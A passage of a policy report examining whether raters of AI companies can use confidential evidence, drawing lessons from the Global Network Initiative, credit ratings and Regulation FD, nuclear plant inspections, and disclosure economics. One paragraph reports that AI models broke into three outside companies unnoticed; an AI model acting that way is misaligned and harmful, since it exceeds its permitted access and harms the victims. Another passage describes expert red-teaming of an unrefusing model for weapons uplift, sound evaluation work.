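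The company and the assessor choose the cases together, so the company could steer the assessor towards its best work. To limit this, GNI's non-company members suggest cases too. If the report omits one of their suggestions, the assessor must name it and explain why. Random selection would protect better against this, but reviewers at least learn which cases the company may have wanted to avoid.

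Information drops out at every step between the company's files and the public:

1. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement and sees what the company is willing to show. The company can withhold material for legal, contractual or competitive reasons, or to protect users' privacy. The assessor must state whether it saw enough and describe any gap that materially affected its work.
2. The assessor writes a report, which can include non-public information only with the company's express permission. The company has two chances to correct errors and remove confidential passages.
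3. A task force of GNI members reads the report on a secure website, without downloading or printing it. It spends at least an hour per company on questions, but may not ask the assessor for anything the company kept out of the report.
4. GNI's board reads the same report, along with a summary of the task force's discussion, and makes the final decision.
5. The public learns the decision and some general lessons. GNI needs the company's permission to publish any non-public information about it.

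The members who read a company's report can include its competitors. That helps explain why a law firm checks every report for antitrust problems before members see it, and it gives companies a good reason to leave out commercially sensitive details. An AI rater that used rival companies as reviewers would probably face a more severe version of this problem, because safety records can reveal a lot about unreleased models.

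The board decides whether the company is trying in good faith to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time. The task force votes on this first, without the company under review. A positive finding needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least half of each group of members. In GNI's sample tally, companies have six of the twelve votes, so they can't approve a company without votes from other groups. The sample includes only one investor, who could block a positive finding alone.

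If the assessor finds a compliance problem, the company has to draw up a plan to fix it and report on its progress. The board can also place a company under special review for 120 days, or longer if the problems persist.

The public result, though, is close to a yes or no. The standard takes account of each company's size and business, and it rewards improvement, so two companies with very different practices can both get a yes. Each company must also publish its own account of the outcome, but it chooses the format, and GNI tells companies to avoid words like "pass". The third-party assessment uses confidential evidence but doesn't give readers a way to compare companies.

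### Scoring only what companies disclose

By contrast, Ranking Digital Rights, which arose from many of the same concerns, publishes scorecards that grade technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, on their public policies. Its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* extend this approach to consumer services such as ChatGPT, but not to models that companies use only internally. The standards exclude non-public policies, as well as accounts by journalists and other third parties. They are still general statements, which the organisation plans to turn into indicators for measuring and comparing companies.

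The standards give no reason for this rule, but their content suggests one. Many of them cover what a company tells its users, such as what data it collects, which activities it forbids, or how to appeal if it restricts their account. Users can't benefit from an appeals procedure that is kept secret, just as outsiders can't benefit from an unpublished safety framework. Relying on public documents also lets readers check the scores and, as Wang and colleagues argued about the White House commitments, lets each company control its own score.

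Confidential evidence can still affect a rating indirectly under this rule. Ranking Digital Rights wants companies to commission independent audits of their models and publish a summary of the findings. An auditor could examine non-public information, and the published summary would count as a disclosure.

Suppose a company publicly promises to act only on written government orders, but its staff in one country regularly remove content when officials phone. A scorecard based on public policies would give the company full credit for the promise. A GNI assessor could find the calls in the case files, and GNI's board could make the company fix the problem, but the public might read only that the company is making a good faith effort.

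Suppose a second company follows the same rule everywhere but has never published it. Ranking Digital Rights would give it no credit for the rule, while GNI could still reach a positive decision. A reader of both sets of results would know which company publishes its rule and that GNI found both companies' efforts acceptable overall, but not which company follows the rule.

GNI's method is probably better at getting a company to change, because its assessors can see what staff do and its board can demand a plan. Ranking Digital Rights tells readers more about how companies differ. Neither publishes grades that reflect what assessors saw in private and that readers can compare across companies, which is what the AI raters would need to do.

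### Credit ratings put private facts into a public letter

Credit rating agencies have long used confidential information to rate companies. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. AAA is the highest grade on the scale used by S&P, one of the largest agencies. Anyone can compare two companies' grades, but the agency may have based them partly on facts that neither company has published.

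*Are Bond Ratings Informative?* (Ederington, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports that S&P has said this non-public information often includes budgets, forecasts and advance notice of events such as mergers. The paper explains that a borrower might want to share it because a letter rating can show investors how the private facts affect the company's credit without giving harmful details to its competitors. An AI company could have the same reason to show a rater its security plans.

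S&P can also warn the public that a rating may soon change by putting the company on its Credit Watch list, marked "positive", "negative" or "developing". An analyst then reviews the rating, possibly after meeting the company's managers, and a committee decides whether to change it. S&P normally finishes within 90 days. After a serious incident, a rater of AI companies could publish a similar notice, without disclosing what might be wrong, so that readers would know not to rely on the old rating while assessors examined the records.

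Agencies can also rate companies that don't cooperate. A company that refuses to share its budgets may still get a rating based on public information, much as DeepSeek gets a grade in the AI Safety Index without answering the survey. But the company loses the chance to add favourable evidence.

### The US rule on selective disclosure

A company that tells a few people important news before everyone else can give them an unfair advantage in the stock market. The US has restricted this since 23 October 2000 through Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD). Cahill's *SEC Amends Regulation FD to Remove the Credit Rating Agency Exemption* (2010) explains that if a listed company gives important non-public information to brokers, investment advisers, shareholders or certain others, it must generally make it public too.

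Rating agencies at first had an exemption. According to the legal news site JD Supra, a company could share confidential information with an agency without publishing it if the agency made its ratings public. Investors could then see a rating that took the company's forecast into account without seeing the forecast itself.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to remove this exemption. The SEC did so in *Removal from Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies*, which took effect on 4 October 2010.

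After this, a company could still share confidential information with a rating agency under a contract, because Regulation FD also allows disclosure to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) also argued that the rule had never covered disclosures to rating agencies, and concluded that companies didn't have to change how they dealt with registered agencies.

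A rater of AI companies could need similar contracts for listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, because an unreported security failure might affect their share prices as well as their safety grades. The rater should probably also bar its assessors from owning or trading shares in the companies they examine.

### Did privileged access make the grades more informative?

From October 2000, Regulation FD barred companies from briefing stock analysts privately but still let them brief rating agencies. *Informational effects of regulation FD* (Jorion, Liu and Shi, 2005) compared how stock prices reacted to rating changes before and after the rule. If investors learn something from a downgrade, the company's shares should fall when the agency announces it.

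They found that both upgrades and downgrades affected prices much more after the rule. Most earlier studies had found no significant reaction to upgrades.

This could have happened even if the agencies knew no more than before. Analysts knew less, so the ratings could reveal more. A safety rater with confidential access could have the same advantage, because most of its readers know only what AI companies publish.

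Ederington and colleagues tested whether investors reacted less to rating changes after the exemption ended in 2010, as would be expected if privileged access had made ratings informative. They compared reactions to 1,643 S&P rating changes from the 32 months before the exemption ended and the 32 months after. They left out any rating change within a few days of other important news about the company, since investors might have been reacting to that news instead.

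| Average price reaction | Before the exemption ended | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, after a downgrade | -2.26% | -0.52%, not significant |
| Shares, after an upgrade | +0.72% | Not significant |
| Shares, after a negative Credit Watch notice | -3.81% | -0.18%, not significant |
| A typical bond, after a downgrade | About -0.54% | About -0.41% |

The share price reactions cover the day of the announcement and the next day, and are measured relative to the market. The drop in the reaction to downgrades was statistically significant. Ederington and colleagues conclude that the agencies had been passing private information to investors through their ratings and lost this advantage when the exemption ended.

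Bond prices continued to react, and their reaction did not differ significantly between the two periods. Ederington and colleagues think this is because many rules refer to ratings. Some pension funds and insurers can hold only highly rated bonds. If a bond's rating falls below the required level, they may have to sell it even if they learn nothing new from the downgrade. Bond prices also reacted more strongly when a rating crossed the line between investment grade and the riskier speculative grade, which fits this explanation.

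So a grade can have large consequences without containing any new information. If governments or insurers attached consequences to AI safety grades, companies would care about the grades, but that wouldn't be evidence that the grades were accurate.

These studies seem to support the case for confidential access, but in both, the period when agencies had an advantage over analysts was also a bad time for the stock market. Technology shares were already falling when the rule took effect in October 2000 and kept falling until 2002, and the financial crisis came shortly before the 2010 change. Investors may react more to rating changes when they are worried about companies failing.

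Ederington and colleagues also adjusted their results for each share's volatility, and the pattern remained. But they measured volatility over a year that ended six months before each rating change. For a downgrade in October 2008, that year ended in April, before the worst of the crisis, so the adjustment would have been too small.

The Dodd-Frank Act changed more than agencies' access to confidential information. Ederington and colleagues cite research that found agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings after the Act. If agencies had started to downgrade companies just to be safe, investors would have had good reason to take the ratings less seriously, even if the agencies still saw the same budgets and forecasts.

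A study of downgrades from 2006 to 2014 avoids part of this problem because it looks at when agencies issue them, not how strongly investors react. *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' own summary, reports that after the exemption ended, agencies became more likely to downgrade a company shortly after it announced its earnings. The result was similar for the first five, ten and thirty days after the announcement.

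They infer that agencies were hearing bad news in private less often and had to wait for companies to publish it. If so, the lawyers who expected little change were wrong. But agencies may still have heard the bad news first and wanted a public reason for the downgrade, in case the company or investors challenged it.

On balance, access probably did make ratings more informative. The evidence on how much is weaker than the fall from 2.26% to 0.52% suggests.

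### When the company pays for its grade

Most large rating agencies charge the companies whose debt they rate. This gives both sides a reason to cooperate, since the company wants a rating investors will accept and the agency wants the business. It also gives the agency a reason to rate generously, because a disappointed company may hire a competitor next time.

Payment can affect how an agency uses private information as well as the final rating. *Revision of Regulation FD under the Dodd-Frank Act* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2017), by the same team as the timing study, argues that agencies are likely to cater to the companies that pay them. It gives this as one reason to expect agencies to rely more on public disclosures after 2010, especially for bad news. An agency that wants to keep a client may avoid pressing it for private information that would lower the client's rating.

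The best-known cautionary example is credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) report that critics blamed credit rating agencies, and rules that relied on their ratings, for overly optimistic and often outdated grades that helped bring the financial system close to collapse. In their own study of US corporate bonds, the researchers found that rating changes were not very informative before the crisis.

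Credit rating agencies were exempt from Regulation FD throughout those years, so privileged access wasn't enough to make their ratings reliable. The study doesn't directly measure rating inflation, though, because a rating can be accurate and still give investors no new information. The most notorious ratings were also for securities built from mortgages, not for ordinary corporate bonds.

This result is in some tension with Jorion and colleagues' finding that rating changes became more informative for shareholders after 2000. The two studies cover different markets and years, so both could be right. A rater of AI companies shouldn't assume that an early gain from confidential access would last, particularly if companies paid for their grades.

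GNI's companies also pay their assessors, but the board makes the final decision, which makes a good result harder to buy. A friendly assessor could still describe the facts generously, and the board members couldn't check because they have no access to the company's files.

### Nuclear plants get a grade that the public never sees

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades American nuclear power plants but keeps the grades from the public. The industry founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

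A team visits each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. It includes INPO staff and experienced employees of other plants, who can recognise good work and shortcuts. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, interviews staff, reads records of equipment failures, and checks whether the plant has fixed the problems found on the previous visit.

INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The plant's managers get a detailed report, and its chief executive hears the result directly. At its annual meeting, INPO has also told chief executives how the plants compare. An executive whose plant gets a poor grade therefore has to face the heads of other companies, who know the business and are unlikely to accept excuses.

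A poor grade also costs money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures the plants against damage and long shutdowns, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The plant operators own this insurer, so a careless company can cost the others money.

Companies that operate American nuclear reactors also share liability for harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, they all have to contribute, and each can owe more than $100 million per reactor. This gives a well-run company a strong reason to want inspectors in a badly run competitor's plant.

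Secrecy probably makes the inspections more candid. Staff can admit mistakes to an INPO team without expecting the press to report them, and inspectors can criticise a plant without alarming the public. In 1992, an appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, could withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had sued for access. INPO had provided the reports voluntarily, and might have stopped if the public could read them.

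The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strengths and weaknesses of this system. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but people who lived nearby had no way to know that, and the owner's leaders had not fixed the problems despite the private pressure.

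INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. In early 1988, it sent the owner's board a severe criticism of the company's management, and top executives soon left. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed to their departure, since the plant had already been closed for months and the company was losing money. The private grades may have worked well at plants whose managers took them seriously, but at Peach Bottom they were not enough without a regulator that could close the plant.

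### Which of these conditions exist for AI companies?

| Arrangement | Why companies take part | What the public learns | Does this reason exist for AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative | Assessment is a duty of membership | A decision on each company, with few details | Partly: some accept it for privacy and free expression, but not for AI safety |
| Ranking Digital Rights | They don't have to; it uses published policies | Scores and the policies behind them | Not needed |
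| Credit ratings | Lenders want a rating, and some rules require one | A comparable letter grade | Mostly no: companies can sell AI services without a safety grade |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Insurance, shared liability and a regulator that can close plants | Almost nothing | Mostly no |

Membership duties would be the easiest of these to copy, because leading AI companies already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum isn't known to inspect or grade its members, but it could make assessments a condition of membership. However, a company that expected a bad result could leave, and GNI's experience suggests that an industry group would publish little about each member.

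The market for credit ratings depends on demand from outside the borrower. A company with no rating may have to pay more to borrow, and some investors may be unable to buy its bonds. Most people who pay for a chatbot don't ask for a safety grade first, but banks, hospitals and governments buy enough AI services that they could start asking for one. They might care more about a grade that reflected confidential evidence than about another score based on system cards.

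Regulation, including the new audit laws for AI, could create some of the same pressure. But the nuclear regulator can close a plant, which is a much stronger threat than a fine for late paperwork. That threat backed INPO's private criticism even when nobody mentioned it.

Shared liability is the condition AI companies are furthest from meeting. The owner of a nuclear reactor in Texas could be billed for an accident at a reactor in Pennsylvania, but OpenAI wouldn't automatically be billed for an accident at xAI. AI companies still have some reason to care about each other's safety, because a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them.

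Nuclear operators also find it easier to share what they know. For much of INPO's history, most of them sold electricity in separate regions, so an operator in Georgia lost few customers by teaching one in Illinois how to maintain its pumps. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, often with similar products. Even if they agreed to share the cost of accidents, they would have good reason to keep a competitor's engineers out of their internal systems. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who don't work for any of the companies.

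## Why do so few companies and raters do it?

Economists have argued that companies should want to reveal how good they are. If any company can prove its quality for free, the best one does so to stand out. If the second best then stays silent, customers lump it in with the worse companies, so it discloses too. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn except the worst, which has nothing to gain. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews later research on it.

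Few AI companies invite assessors in. If the argument held for AI, every company but the worst would do so, and a refusal would identify a company as the worst. Brundage and colleagues looked at the grades from AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, and knew of only limited disclosed efforts to add non-public information to them.

### What happens when disclosure has a cost

In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certification example, a cost of 40 points left only the top fifth of companies applying for exact scores. The same calculation works for any cost *c*, if companies' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers judge silent companies by their average. If every company below some cutoff *x* stays silent, the silent ones average *x*/2. The company exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so

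*x* − *c* = *x*/2,

which gives *x* = 2*c*. A cost of 10 therefore silences every company below 20, or a fifth of them, and a cost of 30 silences three fifths. At 50 or above, nobody discloses, because even a perfect company would end up no better off than the 50 that readers assume when everyone is silent.

The cutoff rises twice as fast as the cost because outsiders judge each silent company by the average of the silent group. When a fairly good company stops disclosing, it raises that average, so the next company up has less to gain from disclosing.

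The reward for disclosing matters as much as the cost. If only a share *s* of a company's audience looks at ratings, the company at the cutoff gains *s* × *x*/2 by disclosing, and the cutoff becomes 2*c*/*s*. If half the audience looks at ratings, a cost of 10 keeps two fifths of companies from disclosing, and a cost of 30 keeps all of them from doing so. A rater can therefore attract more companies by making its checks less costly or by getting more of the companies' customers to read the results.

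Readers may also judge silent companies too generously. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI ratings get little such feedback, since they rarely find out what a silent company was hiding. Suppose disclosing is as bad for a company as losing 10 points. If a fifth of readers assumed that a silent company was average, with a score of 50, a third of companies would stay silent instead of a fifth.

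### When outsiders don't know whether the evidence exists

Companies can have a reason to stay silent even when disclosure is costless, because outsiders may not know whether they have any evidence to disclose. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye described this reason in 1985, and Smith teaches it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* as a standard explanation for silence, alongside disclosure costs.

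Suppose that nine of every twelve companies have measured their own safety, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. The three without evidence have to stay silent, and their average score is 50. Of the nine with evidence, the three that score below 33 also stay silent, and their average is about 17. The six silent companies then average 33, so a company that scores 25 looks better if it stays silent than if it discloses its score. If only half of all companies had evidence, any company scoring below 41 would look better by staying silent.

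*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes an example from July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. Until that review, Anthropic had nothing to disclose, and an outsider could not have distinguished its silence from that of a company covering up a break-in.

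Research cited by Dranove and Jin shows that a duty to disclose can also make companies collect less information. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. An AI company that expected a rater to ask for its test results might likewise run fewer tests. A rater could discourage this by giving marks for running a test, whatever the result.

### Do the economists' assumptions fit AI companies?

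Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the claim that everyone but the worst will disclose. Few of them hold for AI companies.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single, well-defined dimension | No. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind on SaferAI's criteria and loses to it on AI Lab Watch |
| Sellers know their own quality | Only partly. Anthropic found its models' break-ins months late |
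| Disclosure is free | No |
| Competitors don't react to each other's disclosures | Doubtful. A few companies compete closely |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality | Doubtful. Most chatbot users don't ask about safety grades |
| All buyers want the same thing | No. A hospital and a hobby programmer worry about different failures |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Often not, judging by the experiments of Jin and colleagues |
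| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | No. Outsiders have seen little of most companies from the inside |

The argument also assumes that companies can prove what they disclose. In the models that Smith teaches, a company can stay silent but can't lie, for example because an auditor would catch the lie. An AI company with excellent security has no easy way to prove it. A statement on its website isn't enough, because a company with terrible security could publish the same one.

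Disclosure can hurt even a company that does well. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Some cigarettes were less harmful than others, but all the makers avoided discussing long-term harm because the subject would have put people off smoking altogether. An AI company that proved its model was harder to misuse than a competitor's would also remind customers that people can misuse both. And a company with a good result this year may worry that everyone will expect it to publish next year's, which could be worse.

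### What companies stand to lose

The best-documented reason is the risk of revealing trade secrets. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the value of a company's future cash flows. A detailed account of how Anthropic trains its models would fit this definition even if it made Anthropic look very responsible. OpenAI's contracts treat almost anything a tester learns about its business as confidential. By default, OpenAI gives testers only information and models that it intends for the public or for production use, and it provides more when a particular test needs it. Anthropic also cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for its redactions to METR's November report.

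This is a strong reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to refuse a confidential check. Assessors might still carry ideas between competitors, but clean teams could reduce that risk.

The security of model weights is similar. Some leading developers already let conventional security auditors examine their defences, according to Brundage and colleagues. These auditors use established standards such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data, and pay much less attention to problems specific to AI, such as protecting weights. Still, such audits show that a company can let an outsider examine its security controls without making them public.

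Companies might reasonably worry about the assessor's security. METR had between 21 and 50 employees at the end of 2025. A foreign intelligence service might find an organisation of that size easier to break into than OpenAI, and notes on OpenAI's weaknesses would be very valuable to it.

Some test results are dangerous to share. Companies already withhold details of how their models might help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, and Brundage and colleagues note that even the questions and answer keys for such tests can contain information that nobody should spread. But outside specialists already handle this material. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited biology experts to test their own scenarios on a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves, and OpenAI included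 the exercise in its published system cards. A rater could use such scores without seeing the scenarios.

Companies may also fear litigation, though there is less evidence for this explanation. A confidential report that warns of a weakness could become evidence in court that the company knew about it. Companies rarely explain publicly why they turned an assessor down, so it is hard to tell how often legal risk is the reason.

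Going without an audit also carries legal risk. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit could help a company show a court that it took reasonable care. In January 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) noted reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. It said that a listed company that had hired no auditors could face shareholder lawsuits or SEC action if a safety failure caused its share price to fall. Which risk is greater probably depends on what the company expects the auditor to find.

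For the largest companies, staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. An audit at limited assurance might cost $600,000, while Kahn describes investors writing cheques for billions. The engineers and safety researchers who can answer an assessor's questions are harder to spare, especially before a launch, when they are busiest. The price matters more to small companies. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might not launch a product at all if they had to pay for even the lightest audit first. They also warn that if only responsible companies bear these costs, careless competitors gain an advantage.

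### Do companies distrust raters who campaign?

Several of the organisations that assess AI companies, or want others to, also take positions on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's Index gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence for now. AVERI, Brundage's institute, promotes policies that would encourage audits. One of its funders is Fathom, whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, co-wrote with Gillian Hadfield the article urging Congress to pass a bill creating licensed verifiers.

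A company that opposes such policies might not want to give its incident records to people who could use them to argue for new laws. That fear would be sensible even if the assessors were scrupulously honest, because after signing a confidentiality agreement they would still remember what they had read when they next advised a politician.

There is little evidence that this keeps companies away, though. Four of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index didn't answer its survey, but they may have been short of time or had poor answers to give. Google did let AVERI take part in the double-blind test of a Gemini model, but that test exposed very little of Google's confidential information, so it doesn't show that Google would let AVERI read its release records.

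### What puts raters off

Readers cannot check a rating that relies on confidential evidence, so it loses one of the main attractions of a public rating. Ranking Digital Rights and Wang and colleagues both used only public documents. But some existing grades are already less reproducible than they look. Brundage and colleagues point out that the experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index will tend to draw on non-public information they already know. For example, a reviewer who has heard from a friend at xAI that its safety team is overworked can hardly ignore that when choosing a grade. Formal access would at least let the rater tell readers what kind of private evidence it had used.

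Non-disclosure agreements are a bigger deterrent, because signing one may leave a rater able to say less than before. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, the limits on using confidential information don't apply to facts that the tester already knew, received legitimately from someone else, or worked out independently. But the tester has to be able to document this, and the exception for independent work covers only staff "who have had no access" to the confidential material.

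For a rater, this would mean keeping two teams, so that the people who write the public grades never see what the assessors saw. A large accounting firm could do that, but AI Lab Watch has a staff of one. If the man who runs it signed such an agreement and later marked OpenAI down for something in a public document, he might have to prove that he had found it there.

Assessors may also fear lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which an auditor reports honestly, the company's share price falls, and the company sues the auditor. Most auditors have far less money than the companies they would examine, so they might turn down the riskiest companies, where an audit would be most useful.

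Uneven participation makes it harder to compare companies. Brundage and colleagues reported that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. They knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. A rater with confidential evidence on only two of nine companies would know much more about those two, but not necessarily whether they were better than the rest.

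Some of this unevenness comes from the law. China requires companies to store personal information and what it calls "important data" inside the country, and to get government approval before sending it abroad. The United States restricts some foreign countries' access to AI-related data and technology. An American assessor might therefore be unable to examine DeepSeek's logs remotely, and a Chinese assessor might be unable to examine OpenAI's, even if the company agreed. The AI Safety Index rates three Chinese companies, so this would affect a third of its grades.

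Qualified assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Kahn adds that people who understand both the technology and its governance often get lucrative job offers from the companies they would audit. At the highest assurance level, some assessors might need government security clearances.

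Funding is also limited. AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to pay 14 people for two years, and had raised $7.5 million when it launched. It doesn't plan to sell audits itself, but its budget gives an idea of how much money non-profits in this field have. One round of moderate-assurance audits for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost more than two thirds of AVERI's $13 million target.

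Freedman and Hadfield disagree that talent is the problem. They write that METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity companies and big audit firms already have much of the expertise, but that there is no system that requires and rewards independent checks. Both views may be right, depending on how many companies are checked and how thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues think existing talent could probably cover most companies at the lower assurance levels, but not all of them at the highest.

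Even a rater with enough skilled staff would sometimes have nothing definite to check. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for an outsider to confirm, and that the field has no generally accepted and detailed audit criteria. If a company promises "appropriate" monitoring, an assessor can read every log and still not know whether the company kept its promise.

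### Who pays the assessors, and who can send them away?

Philanthropists and AI companies provide most of the money for outside assessments. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results, but an assessor who wants to work on future models still has a reason to judge the current one favorably.

In some settings, financial auditors treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor that worked only for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and charged them all the same, would get 11% of its fees from each. If only five of them hired it, each would provide 20%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limits may be hard to meet in such a small industry, and suggest that auditors could also take on other kinds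 of clients.

Owning shares causes a similar conflict. Many of the leading experts on frontier AI used to work for these companies and still hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts.

Philanthropic funding can also raise doubts about a rater's independence. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes safety standards for AI and would benefit if auditors checked companies against them. AVERI also told Kahn that it had received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. A company that disliked AVERI's conclusions could cite this funding to question them, though the funding doesn't show that AVERI's work is biased.

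An assessor that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because it needs access. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but it couldn't do them if companies stopped showing it their models. Brundage and colleagues worry that this dependence puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that might lose them future access. Press coverage adds to the pressure, since a company that gets bad headlines after an honest report may be less open next time.

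In other industries, this kind of pressure can work without anyone making a threat. Dranove and Jin cite research on American garages that test car exhaust, where a reputation for easy passes can attract more customers. Many local authorities therefore test the inspectors anonymously.

Reputation doesn't always keep an assessor honest. According to another study in their review, it does so for credit rating agencies only if they earn a large share of their income from rating simple products, presumably because they then have a lot of safe business to lose. METR and Apollo Research have no such business, but the big accounting firms do. That is a reason to involve the accounting firms, though not a decisive one, because Arthur Andersen had plenty of ordinary clients when it collapsed in the Enron scandal.

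There is little direct evidence of how dependence affects findings about AI companies. METR's experience with Anthropic is encouraging. METR criticised the company's risk reports in March and May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than before. But this is a single relationship, and outsiders might never hear about another that ended after a harsh draft.

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for audits and want progress towards them by the end of 2026. They recommend none in particular, because there is little evidence on how well they work. An industry-wide levy would make auditors most independent of the companies they audit, provided that the companies didn't choose the auditors. Business customers in high-risk sectors could pay, though each would prefer that the others did.

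Insurers would want accurate results, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they might care most about ordinary failures that lead to claims. A policy that pays out at most $1 billion gives the insurer no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $2 billion and one that costs $200 billion.

Making assessors disclose their conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. Dranove and Jin cite research in which people didn't discount biased advice enough even when they knew about the bias, and advisers who had disclosed their bias felt freer to exaggerate.

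### What would remain if companies were willing?

The table lists a remedy for each obstacle, and most of the remedies come from Brundage and colleagues. "Documented" means a contract, a company's or rater's statement, a refusal or published figures support it.

| Obstacle | Evidence | Proposed remedy | If companies were willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Documented in contracts and redactions | Reading rooms, clean teams | Shrinks, but assessors would still need these protections |
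| Security of weights | Mostly argued | Screened specialists, work on company premises | Shrinks |
| Hazardous test results | Documented: companies withhold details | Specialists who pass on only conclusions | Affects publication only |
| Lawsuits against companies | Argued | Recognised standards of care | Remains |
| Staff time | Rough cost estimates | Automated checks, a standard process | Remains for small companies |
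| Distrust of campaigning raters | Argued | A separate auditor with public oversight | Disappears |
| Grades that readers can't reproduce | Documented in some raters' rules | A second auditor who repeats the work | Remains |
| Limits on criticism | Documented in OpenAI's contract | Standard contract terms | Mostly disappears |
| Lawsuits against assessors | Argued | Legal protection for honest work | Mostly disappears, since companies could promise not to sue |
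| Uneven participation | Documented | Audits as a condition of government contracts | Remains across some borders |
| Too few assessors | Documented in staff numbers | Accreditation, training for academics | Gets worse at first |
| No agreed criteria | Documented | Detailed shared standards | Remains |
| Dependence on pay and access | Payment documented, effect argued | Levies, payment by insurers | Remains while companies can withdraw |

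The explanation with the strongest evidence is companies' control over what assessors publish, and companies could give up much of that control immediately. They could base their terms on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, assessors choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest and never accept payment that depends on the results. A rater would still have to add the right to lower a grade to those terms.

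If all nine companies in the AI Safety Index accepted such terms, the shortage of assessors would probably become the main obstacle. Raters could start with limited assurance, or examine a single subject at all nine companies rather than assess one company fully. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training graduate students and professors to do some of the work. That could help quickly, but many of the students may hope to work for the companies they examine.

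Forcing unwilling companies to take part isn't necessarily an improvement. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result that if companies stay silent only because disclosure is costly, compulsory disclosure costs society more than it is worth. But that result comes from a model of buyers and sellers, and an accident with a powerful AI system could also hurt people who never bought anything from the company.

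## Will the laws and commitments of 2026 give raters more to work with?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Both changes should give more outsiders access to confidential records, but a rater can use the findings only if they become public and identify the company.

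### Laws that make companies describe themselves

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mostly require developers to report on their own safety work, and neither state makes them hire an auditor. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the usual obligations under these laws and parts of the EU's AI Act, such as risk assessments, system cards and incident reports.

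SB 53 still helps raters who use public documents, because it now requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also state how much outside evaluators helped assess the risks. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. A marked redaction is more useful to a rater than no mention at all, because the company at least claims to have something there.

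The records that raters would most like to see go to the government. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The office's public reports on incidents are to contain only anonymised, combined information, so a rater could not learn from them whether xAI had more incidents than Anthropic. Illinois imposes similar duties, requiring developers to report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

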